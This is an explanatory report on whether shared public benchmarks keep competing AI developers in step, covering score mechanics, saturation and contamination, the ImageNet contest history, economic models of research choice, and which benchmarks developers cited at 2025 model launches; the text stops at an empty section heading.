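# Public benchmarks as shared targets for competing AI developers

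## What a shared benchmark is and how it could keep rivals in step

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The tasks might be answering chemistry questions, fixing software faults or labelling photographs. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek train models and publish their scores on many of the same benchmarks. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models, based either on benchmark scores or on votes by people who compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one.

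*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces shared benchmarks to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency and a main funder of early AI, needed to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. DARPA adopted what was later called the Common Task Framework, in which every team worked on the same concrete problem with the same public data, and the agency judged the results on data the teams had not seen. This tool for funding decisions became the field's usual way of judging work. It also helped coordinate research, because a public score gave scattered researchers a common problem to work on.

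It is harder to say whether public scores now coordinate competing companies. Rival developers may build the same skills at the same time because they are chasing the same scores, or for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks.

### How a score comes about

Imagine a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, in each of which the model has to repair a fault in a small bookkeeping program. A grader, in this case a script, runs a set of checks on the repaired program and marks the task as a pass or a fail. A model that passes 62 tasks scores 62%.

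Whoever runs the test makes several choices that affect the score, such as how many attempts the model gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of repairing a certain fault on any one try. With four independent tries, and a pass if any of them works, its chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A model that can run the program and read the error messages will also usually do better than one that has to write its repair without doing so. The software that supplies a model with its tools and instructions is called a scaffold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that switching only the scaffold changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Grading varies too, since some graders compare an answer with a key and others are themselves AI models. Two developers that both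 report 62% may therefore have run rather different tests.

Then there is chance. If the 100 tasks are a random sample of all such faults, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which comes to 4.9 percentage points for a score of 62%. Say a rival's model scores 70%. The standard error of the eight-point difference is about 6.7 points, and the gap would have to exceed 13 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. (Comparing the two models task by task can sharpen this somewhat, since both face the same faults.)

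Two years later, the five best models score 97%, 97%, 96%, 96% and 95%. The test is now saturated, meaning that the top models score too close to its ceiling for it to separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index. It divides the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get *R*, then computes exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. The standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself, so that a few very large benchmarks do not distort the comparison. The invented test's index is 0.95. In its early days, when the first model scored 70% and the fifth 35%, it would have been 0.06.

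Of the 60 real language benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. But the index measures only how close the leading models' scores are. Five leading models that all scored about 20% would also have a high index, so Akhtar and colleagues use a separate term, stagnation, for scores that cluster well below the ceiling.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Suppose 20 of the 100 faults appeared on a public website, along with their repairs, and a developer copied the site into its training data. A model that reproduces all 20 published repairs and can repair 60% of unfamiliar faults will score 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68%. If three developers copied the same site, their scores would rise together even though none of their models had become better at repairing programs. Keeping the tasks secret is the obvious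 defence against leaks, but it may do little against saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though their sample included only four private ones.

Developers tend to move on from saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and that recent reports tend to use harder tests. A developer may also drop a test because it is expensive to run or because the result would look bad. Whatever the reason, rivals continue to share a target only if they move to the same replacement tests.

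### From a public score to similar gains

The suspected mechanism has four steps: everyone can see the scores, leading on the benchmark brings a reward, developers therefore invest in the skill it measures, and rivals make similar gains because they are all investing in the same skill. Each step depends on an assumption that could easily be false.

A score can serve as a common target only if rivals report the same test under roughly comparable conditions and people whose opinion matters look at the results. The ranking need not be accurate, because a company can still chase first place if its customers take the ranking seriously. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a statistical audit of 14 benchmarks, found more than one model in the leading tier of 12 of them, so first place on those 12 depended partly on luck in the choice of tasks.

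A lead on a benchmark also has to bring in business. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but better models would presumably sell better even if nobody published a ranking. A developer can also do good business well below the top of the leaderboard. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which draws on usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, two services that sell access to models, found that no single model dominated across uses and that open-source models sold for 90% less than closed ones of comparable ability.

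In late 2025, OpenAI reacted to a rival's results. Google released its Gemini 3 model in November, with strong scores in mathematics, code and reasoning about images and text together. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in a memo to staff. According to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, he moved resources to ChatGPT, delayed the company's advertising plans and promised a new model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own evaluations. The Wall Street Journal and Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, reported that Altman also wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", a leaderboard based on users' votes. Fortune (2025) reported that a week later the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the alert was largely about improving the models faster in their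 "focus areas".

Here management explicitly aimed for a leaderboard position. But Gemini had also grown to 650 million monthly users by October, and a competitor growing that fast gives a company reason enough for alarm, even without a leaderboard.

Developers also have to spend their money on improving the skill being tested, not merely on raising the score. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions companies that reportedly spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to achieve top results on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Such spending can raise a score without improving the underlying model.

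There is some evidence of how developers direct training. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that supply them with reinforcement-learning environments. These are simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Some closely resemble a benchmark, giving the model a software project with a bug and a set of failing tests, much as SWE-bench Verified does. A task typically costs between $200 and $2,000. One founder said that laboratories "index very heavily on what's valuable and what is quantifiable". That remark only partly supports the chain, because although a benchmark makes a skill quantifiable, software is also an enormous market, and developers would want models that write good code even without benchmarks.

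Finally, similar spending has to produce similar improvement within a short period. This is most likely where rivals have comparable staff, chips and data, or share a supplier. Barber and Denain found that suppliers sell some environments to several laboratories at once and charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, which gives buyers a financial reason to train on the same material as their competitors. However, a developer with a particular strength may do better by building on it than by matching everyone else, as in the contest model that Raman, Fang and Chen present in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026). They also found rivals drawing closer in their leaderboard data, but caution that the data cannot show that evaluation was the cause.

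Rivals might equally stay close because they buy the same hardware, read the same published methods or copy one another. They might also stay close because one general ability underlies all the scores, as the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across 17 benchmarks might suggest. Evidence that benchmarks keep rivals in step would have to show gains that begin after a benchmark becomes prominent and that are larger on the skill it measures than on related skills that have no benchmark. Such evidence is hard to find because skills without a benchmark are seldom measured well.

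### Four meanings of convergence

People who say that AI developers are converging may mean different things. Most often they mean convergence in performance level, which is how good a model is overall. They may also mean convergence in capability profile, which is a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses relative to its overall level. The invented scores below show two developers with the same performance level but different capability profiles.

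| | Mathematics | Coding | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Developer B | 60 | 80 | 70 | 70 |

Subtracting the average of 70 from each score gives A a profile of +10, −10, 0 and B a profile of −10, +10, 0. These profiles are opposites, and a customer who needs software written would not treat the two as interchangeable. In a monoculture, competing developers' models have nearly the same capability profile, though their overall levels can differ. A third developer with scores of 50, 30 and 40 would have the same profile as A but much lower scores.

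The choice of measure can hide this. Researchers often compare two lists of numbers by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are in the same proportions and −1 when they are exact opposites. The cosine similarity of the raw scores in the table is 0.97, which makes A and B look nearly identical, but that of their deviations from the average is −1. For this reason, Raman and colleagues remove each developer's overall strength and the average difficulty of each category before they analyse real ratings.

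Much of the published evidence covers only models' overall level of performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks ratings on Arena, the leaderboard in Altman's memo. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was rated 1,322 and Google's 1,117. By March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all rated between 1,481 and 1,503. On this chess-style scale, a model with a 205-point lead wins about 76% of votes against its rival, and one with a 22-point lead wins about 53%. A single rating per developer is not enough to tell whether the four models are good at the same things.

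Developers can also converge in the timing of their gains. A synchronized gain is a large rise in several developers' scores on the same skill within a short period, and it need not close the gap between them. If A's coding score rises from 60 to 75 in the same spring that B's rises from 80 to 95, B is still 20 points ahead. A developer that catches up three years late has converged in level but not in timing.

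The remaining sense concerns research methods. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that benchmarking helped to concentrate AI research on ever-larger deep learning models, which are large artificial neural networks. By "monoculture" they mean similarity in how researchers work rather than in what the resulting models do well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a literature review, sets out the reasoning: benchmarks suit methods whose accuracy rises reliably with scale, and where only a record score earns a prestigious publication, refining a proven method is the safe choice. Several older approaches faded quickly after about 2014, but deep learning may have displaced them simply because it worked better, so their decline alone doesn't show how much benchmarks contributed. Even when two developers use the same method, they can apply it to different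 data and end up with different strengths.

### Why it matters for races between developers

The difference between these kinds of convergence matters because developers may be racing towards automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of the people who build AI. If such systems help develop their successors faster, a small lead could grow. Suppose one developer automates its research three months before its nearest rival and then progresses four times as fast as before. By the time the rival automates its own research, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate. If automation speeds up research only slightly, the lead stays close to three months.

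If common targets keep rivals close, several developers may reach automated research at about the same time. Each would then risk being overtaken if it paused for safety work, but none would hold the technology alone. If they don't, one developer may get far ahead and have more time to be careful, with less pressure of any kind from competitors.

We cannot tell from equal performance levels which of these to expect. Developers A and B tie on average, but if automating research depends mostly on coding, B is likely to do it first. The race depends on when each developer improves at the particular skills that research requires, and a wide gap in those skills may not show in an overall ranking.

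## ImageNet: how one contest drew researchers to one method

Before 2012, programs that recognised objects in photographs mostly relied on visual features that engineers had designed by hand. By 2014, almost every team in the field's main contest used neural networks. The organisers recorded each year's entrants, methods and scores, so we can follow the change team by team.

### The contest and its winners

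ImageNet is a database of about 14 million labelled photographs, which were used in a yearly contest from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the contest's organisers, describes its first five years. The contest had more than a million images and 1,000 kinds of object, compared with about 20,000 images and 20 kinds in an older contest, PASCAL VOC.

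Entrants trained their programs on labelled photographs and then ran them on test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. They sent their answers to the organisers' server by a deadline, the organisers released all the results together, and the most successful teams explained their methods at a workshop. Each photograph had one correct label but might show several objects, so a program could make five guesses. The top-5 error is the share of test photographs for which all five guesses are wrong. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%, the same as one team's result in 2014.

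The winning systems of 2010 and 2011 worked in two stages. Hand-written procedures turned each photograph into numbers describing its edges and textures, and a statistical classifier then learned which numbers went with which label. A convolutional neural network learns both stages from the labelled photographs. It passes many small filters over the image, feeds the results through further layers, and adjusts the filters during training to reduce its errors.

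In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning version had trained on extra ImageNet photographs, but a version trained only on the contest's own data still had an error rate of 16.4%. The 99.9% confidence interval around each team's score was about half a percentage point either way, so luck in the choice of test photographs could not explain the gap.

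| Year | Winner | Winner's method | Winner's error | Runner-up's error | Teams, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed features | 28.2% | 33.6% | 11 |
| 2011 | Xerox | Hand-designed features | 25.8% | 31.0% | 4 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | Convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% | 6 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Convolutional network | 11.7% | 13.0% | 24 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | Convolutional network | 6.7% | 7.3% | 36 |

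These figures, from Russakovsky and colleagues, cover entries that used only the contest's data. Microsoft's ResNet, another convolutional network, won in 2015.

*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, a history of the shift to deep learning, notes that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one entered in 2012. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the "vast majority" of entries used convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all teams did in 2014. Some of the teams that switched had competed against AlexNet. Oxford's VGG team had an error rate of 27.0% in 2012 with hand-designed features, and 7.3% in 2014 with networks of up to 19 layers.

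In 2013, nine of the 18 teams in the classification task beat AlexNet's 16.4% error rate on the same test. This was a synchronized gain, as defined in the previous section, and it came with convergence in research methods. It is less clear whether the rival networks also had the same strengths and weaknesses. The organisers' breakdown by category pools the best results from all entries, so it shows that hooks and water bottles were hard to recognise but not whether every network struggled with them.

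### How the method spread

Neural networks had a poor reputation before 2012. They were slow to train, and good results took a lot of trial and error. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher who took part in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls "a lot of stigma" and thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, acceptance might have taken many more years. A ten-point lead on a test that sceptics had also entered was much harder to dismiss than a demonstration on data that the method's supporters had chosen themselves.

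Rivals could then copy the method. The Toronto team published a paper in December 2012, the training photographs were available to all, and the network ran on ordinary graphics cards. Clarifai's winning networks of 2013 also ran on this kind of hardware and also switched off random parts of the network during training, which helps stop it memorising its examples. By 2014, VGG could build on Caffe, a software package by Yangqing Jia, who had competed for Berkeley the year before.

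Other approaches also became less prominent outside the contest. Koch and Peterson, whose argument about a research monoculture appears in the previous section, tracked five approaches through 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018. Output on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while output on the others stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. The same year, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference devoted to deep learning, as *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) recounts. The older methods still worked, and one family of hand-designed features, Fisher vectors, performed strongly in every contest from 2010 to 2014.

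*Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for the new methods, not their cause. AlexNet's design was close to that of a network LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. Andrew Ng and his students had shown in 2007 that graphics cards could greatly speed up training, and neural networks were also making progress on other image collections and on language. Researchers would probably have adopted neural networks without the contest, but the change would have taken longer and fewer of them would have switched at the same time.

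Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, thinks the contest may have decided which method won. He cites later work in which a different architecture matched AlexNet's improvement while needing less computation and being easier to explain. If someone had entered it in 2012, he argues, funding and researchers might have gone to that design instead. This is possible, but nobody had such an entry ready then, and Koch and Peterson report that the established alternatives could not make as much use of graphics cards or larger datasets.

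### Whether shared tests narrow research

Something similar had happened in speech recognition, the subject of DARPA's first shared test. Allen Sears, a manager at the agency, proposed the test in 1985, with research money as the prize. The first competition, in 1987, matched a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's model won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively.

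Yet for the next 25 years, shared tests did not lead researchers to settle on one method. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had supporters, and each rose and fell in popularity. According to Koch and Peterson, this was because scarce data and computing power kept the approaches fairly close in accuracy, and because researchers also cared about other qualities. For instance, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Later papers mostly replaced these plots with tables of accuracy alone.

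After 2012, deep learning kept improving as its users added data and computing power, and companies such as Google and Facebook had plenty of both. An Apple scientist told Koch and Peterson that adding more data and computing power was "the path of least resistance", because the gain might shrink but was guaranteed, unlike an intellectual breakthrough. Koch and Peterson found essentially no major innovations in network design between 2017 and 2021. A shared benchmark thus seems to narrow research most when one method improves reliably with more money and the tests measure little besides accuracy. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, adds that deep learning and benchmarking reinforced each other, because deep networks are hard to understand from the inside, which left researchers more dependent on benchmark scores to judge them.

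Narrowing research to one method does harm if researchers drop another too early. In the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out that this once happened to neural networks. Support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and most researchers moved to them. In machine translation, neural approaches existed by 1997 but became competitive only once better hardware, data and training methods were available. Researchers introducing an unfamiliar idea also have to match rivals who have had years to tune theirs. But neural translation did eventually succeed on the benchmarks, and Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarking has been unusually effective at producing progress.

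Donoho goes further and credits the speed of recent AI progress to the combination of shared data, shared code and public contests. With all three, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. The score also gives everyone the same reason to care about the result. The speech contests fit his account well, since two rounds did more to settle the dispute between rule-based and statistical methods than years of argument.

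There is also evidence that ImageNet's winners were better in general, not just on one collection of photographs. Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web material designed to resemble ImageNet in little except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era networks on it from scratch, the networks finished in the same order, although accuracy figures themselves do not carry over between datasets in this way. Teams that copied a winner were therefore copying a real improvement. However, the comparison covers designs that had already succeeded on ImageNet, so it does not show how far an abandoned approach might have gone with the same investment.

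### Competing for one prize

Economists have studied this problem more generally. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that when only the winner is rewarded, competing researchers independently make the same discovery more often than is good for society.

A simplified, hypothetical example shows why competing laboratories may choose the same method even when the public would benefit from more variety. Two laboratories want the same prize. Method A has a 50% chance of working, and method B, independently, has a 30% chance. A method works either for everyone who tries it or for no one, and if several laboratories succeed, each is equally likely to be first. If both choose A, each has a 25% chance of the prize. A laboratory that switches to B wins if B works and A fails, and wins half the time if both work, so its chance is 22.5% (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 ×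 0.3 × 0.5). Neither switches, even though a switch by one would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 50% to 65%. Both stay with A because a prize taken from a rival is worth as much to them as one that nobody else would have won, while the public gains only from the second.

Now suppose there are ten laboratories. If all use A, each has a 5% chance of the prize, and one that switches to B raises its chance to 16.5%. The same reward now encourages them to use different methods. Philosophers of science have discussed this effect at length. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagines chemists choosing between two theories. *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage in which one experiment moves the odds from 51–49 for the old theory to 51–49 against it, and every rational chemist switches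 theories at once. The community would do better to keep some people on each theory. Kitcher argued that self-interest could produce this division, since a scientist may prefer a less likely theory with fewer competitors. In 2003 Michael Strevens applied the argument to science's custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first.

In the example, suppose A works with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. If *n* − 1 rivals stay on A, a laboratory gains by switching to B when *q* is greater than *p*/(*n*(1 − *p*) + *p*). With ten laboratories and *p* at 50%, B needs only about a 9% chance of working to be the better choice. If *p* rises to 95%, B needs more than 65%. AlexNet's victory had roughly this effect. It turned convolutional networks from a doubtful option into an almost certain way of beating the old record, and most teams then used them even though the field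 was crowded.

Rivals also need to know what the others are doing. The Kitcher and Strevens models assume that scientists know how everyone else is spending their effort and how likely each project is to succeed. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg found that slightly weakening these two assumptions changes the outcome substantially. A laboratory also has little reason to gamble on B if a close second earns nearly as much as first.

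Economic models differ for similar reasons. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) found that firms competing for a single patent have no preference for similar projects as such. *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016) found that more intense competition increases the variety of projects that firms develop. These results suggest that a race for first place does not always lead to copying. The ImageNet teams converged because a far better method had appeared and they could see how it worked.

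### Scores without methods

Leading developers today often publish a model's scores without explaining how they trained it. Donoho calls a contest with shared data but no shared code a "proprietary-methods challenge". He gives the example of the million-dollar prize that Netflix awarded in 2009 for better predictions of customers' film ratings. Rivals in such a contest learn who won, but they cannot build on the winning code or easily check whether the method was a real advance or a lucky set of adjustments. *From inference to prediction* (2026), a study of machine learning across the sciences, describes 2015 to 2021 as a period in which researchers could train and report deep learning models and, in principle, replicate them.

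When a developer publishes a score without the method, competitors still learn that the result is possible. That may persuade a company to spend heavily on the same skill, and it may have helped spread the practice of training models to reason at length after 2024. But each company then has to work out its own method, unless it can hire people who know how or read about it in someone else's paper. Companies working separately may reach similar scores by different methods, so outsiders can now infer less about how competitors work from a close race on a leaderboard than they could in 2014.

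## Launch announcements in 2025: which tests developers shared

The ImageNet teams all entered one contest, but a company launching a model today can choose from hundreds of tests and publish only the results it likes. Public scores would be unlikely to lead rivals to build the same skills if those rivals mostly chose different tests. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) counted the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when launching models in 2025. Most of the 231 benchmarks appeared in only one developer's announcements, but a small group of mathematics, science and coding tests appeared in many.

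### Counting the tests

Baack and his co-authors picked developers that did well on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard (since renamed Arena) and had models listed as "notable" in Stanford's 2025 AI Index. Seven were American or European: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The other four (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai) were Chinese.

The developers released 139 models during the year, and 112 of those releases came with at least one benchmark result. The team manually recorded every benchmark mentioned in the launch announcements. They merged different ways of scoring the same test into one entry, and where a test changes over time, they used the launch date and footnotes to work out which version the developer had run. For the analysis, they counted different sizes of a model as one release, because some developers publish many sizes and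 others few. Their percentages are consistent with about 94 releases after this merging.

The popularity ranking scores each test by the geometric mean of the number of developers that report it and the number of releases in which it is reported, √(developers × releases). Counting only releases would have let a prolific developer push its favourite test to the top. A test that one developer reports in 36 releases scores 6, while a test that nine developers report in 16 releases scores 12.

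The dataset covers a single year, so it cannot show whether rivals' choices are growing more alike. It includes press releases and company blogs but not research papers or model cards, the more technical documents that often accompany a launch. One person sorted the benchmarks by skill and the co-authors then reviewed the result, but this sorting does not affect the counts of who reported which test. Because the dataset records which tests a developer mentioned but not the scores, it can show that developers shared targets but not whether they made similar gains.

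### A small core and a long tail

Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release. Baack and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of tests is fragmented and that readers can rarely compare models across announcements.

Counting benchmarks in this way can make developers look more different than they are. If 11 developers each reported the same 15 tests and 13 more that nobody else used, 143 of the 158 tests (91%) would each appear on only one developer's list, even though more than half of every list would be the same.

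Only about 17 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, was the most common, appearing in 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common test appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Two releases picked at random have about a 22% chance of both reporting AIME 2025 and about a 2% chance of both reporting the fifteenth test.

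This is partly because the dataset also covers models that generate images, audio or video, for which a mathematics score would be irrelevant. Different developers may also report tests that are similar but not identical. Almost three-quarters of the releases (74.5%) highlighted at least one of five popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

The ten most popular benchmarks, with their popularity ranks among all developers and within each group, were:

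| Benchmark | Content | All | Western | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | 6 | 2 | 30 |
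| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9 | 12 | 8 |
| MMLU | Broad academic knowledge | 10 | 14 | 8 |

Of the 24 skill labels given to the top 15 tests, ten (41.7%) were "Math". One test can have several labels, and only four of the ten tests labelled "Math" consist entirely of mathematics: the two AIME sets, an older collection called MATH, and HMMT 2025, which comes from another school competition. The rest are broad exams. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam but only 11% of MMLU-Pro, and GPQA Diamond has none, according to the paper's own breakdown of its questions into chemistry, physics and biology.

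A more common feature of the popular tests is that a grader can easily check the answers, against a key or by running code. Skills that can be checked this way are also easier to train through reinforcement learning. Developers may therefore have settled on mathematics and programming because these skills are convenient to train, and reported the matching benchmarks afterwards.

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, found a similar imbalance in a registry of 248 benchmarks. They weighted each benchmark by its academic citations and, to a lesser extent, its GitHub stars, then divided that weight among its authors' institutions. The resulting Gini coefficient was 0.89, where 0 means all institutions have equal influence and a value close to 1 means one institution has nearly all of it. Three countries produced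 83% of the benchmarks. The institutional attributions are approximate, because a language model supplied them from the authors' names and papers, and citations don't measure how often developers mention a benchmark at product launches. Still, both studies found heavy reliance on a few tests even though many were available. In a simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, introducing new benchmarks faster reduced the concentration, while harsher penalties for overfitting to a test made little difference.

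### Western and Chinese developers

AIME 2025 and SWE-bench Verified rank equally high among Western and Chinese developers. The popularity of other tests varies much more by region. MMMU ranks second among Western developers and thirtieth among Chinese ones, while MMMLU, a translation of MMLU into other languages, ranks eighth and forty-fifth, respectively.

These differences need not reflect different research priorities. MMMU requires a model to read images, so a company whose main models handle only text has no score to report. LiveCodeBench ranks first among Chinese developers and among open-weight models, which anyone can download, but fourteenth among closed models. Because Chinese developers release most of their models with open weights, its rank may depend as much on how a company distributes its models as on where the company is based. The sample also includes only four Chinese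 developers, so one company's habits can greatly change a test's rank.

The four Chinese developers overlapped slightly more in their choice of benchmarks than the seven Western developers did, even though a smaller group has fewer chances to overlap. Of the benchmarks the Chinese developers used, 64.7% appeared in only one Chinese developer's announcements, compared with 70.3% for the Western group.

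### The move to agentic tests

During 2025, developers put less emphasis in their announcements on mathematics, coding and general knowledge and more on agentic skills, such as using software tools and planning a task over many steps. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks that developers highlighted dated from 2025, as did seven of the 13 tool-use benchmarks but only eight of the 51 mathematics benchmarks.

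Rivals changed direction at about the same time, but they were probably not following a common target. Apart from SWE-bench Verified, which the dataset classes as coding, no agentic test reached the top 15. The tests had little time to catch on, but that is only a partial explanation, since Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 and was among the year's ten most popular tests. It seems more likely that developers turned to agents because customers wanted them, or because models had just become good enough to work as agents, and that each developer then looked for tests to demonstrate the new skill. In that case, the benchmarks did not cause the change in research.

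### Tests that developers write themselves

Developers wholly or partly wrote 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. Nineteen of these came out in 2025, and OpenAI highlighted ten of its own. Among benchmark authors generally, 43.9% now work at companies and 39.0% are academics. For benchmarks published in 2025, 49.3% of authors work at companies and 33.0% are academics. Among the new tests that Western developers highlighted, 64.5% of authors worked in industry.

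If a company writes a test for something its model does unusually well, rivals have little reason to use it, and it may become one of the many tests that few developers report. But OpenAI also created SimpleQA and produced SWE-bench Verified from an earlier academic benchmark, and its competitors adopted both. A developer can choose what its rivals work towards if they adopt its test, and it has a head start because it knew the test first. Company-written benchmarks can therefore make developers more or less alike, depending on whether others adopt them.

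### What an announcement leaves out

Baack and colleagues describe the benchmarks that developers highlight as "flexible narrative devices" that serve a company's market position more than scientific comparison. Developers' inconsistent labels for tests support this. LiveCodeBench consists of programming tasks, but only 53.7% of the releases that mentioned it presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI first labeled it coding and later "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

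They also point to Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research, yet more than 60% of the exam's mentions came after that. This is weaker evidence because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only about 18% of the exam, so these errors would affect roughly one question in 20. A test published in January would probably also collect most of its mentions later in the year, as it became better known.

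If announcements are marketing, they are a poor guide to what developers work on, and can make developers' goals look either more or less alike than they are. Suppose two companies train for the same 20 tests. One is ahead on 11 and the other on nine, and each announces only the tests it wins. Their announcements would have no tests in common, although their targets are identical. None of the 231 benchmarks in the real announcements dealt with safety or bias, which developers usually cover in their model cards instead. The share of benchmarks used by only one developer, 63.2%, may therefore overstate how much developers' actual goals differ.

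Announcements can also make developers look more alike than they are. A developer may report an AIME 2025 score because everyone else does, even if it hasn't spent much on mathematics. The test has only 30 problems and costs little to run, so leaving it out might look like hiding a bad result.

### Who rewards a high score

A developer has reason to pursue a high score if it brings publicity, customers, investment or staff. The evidence is clearest for publicity. In December 2023, Google's chief executive announced that a version of Gemini had scored 90.0% on MMLU, which The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) gives as an example of companies boasting about test results. Journalists often help spread such figures. Baack and his co-authors cite an analysis by media researcher Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found that industry sources tend to lead AI news coverage and that reporters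 often take their claims at face value.

Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that a single benchmark score is not enough for an organisation deciding where to use AI, and that providers should report performance by type of task so that customers can apply their own weights. A hypothetical model that scores 90 on mathematics and 60 on reviewing contracts averages 75, but a law firm that spends 90% of its time on contracts and 10% on calculations should expect 63. If buyers made this calculation, they would favour models with different strengths, and developers would have less reason to compete for the same overall rank.

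Some buyers evidently run their own tests. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how informative benchmarks are for practitioners, sorted its participants' comments by topic, with 34 entries for external or industry-standard benchmarks, 33 for internal ones, and 76 for problems with existing benchmarks. These counts reflect what participants discussed rather than what they bought, but they make it doubtful that public scores determine many purchases.

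The effect on investment is harder to establish because a developer with high scores usually also has growing revenue, well-known researchers and a good model, any of which could attract investors. One way to isolate the effect of the score would be to compare developers that narrowly took first place on a prominent benchmark with those that narrowly missed it. If the gap is small enough to be luck, the models are about equally good, so any difference in the money raised afterwards would probably be due to the ranking. This comparison is difficult because only a handful of companies compete for first place and each raises money rarely. Economists have begun to study the subject, including Chan (2026) in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

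Recruitment poses the same problem. Researchers may prefer to join the laboratory at the top of the leaderboard, but that laboratory can usually also offer high pay and plenty of computing power.

### Whether leaderboards steer academic researchers

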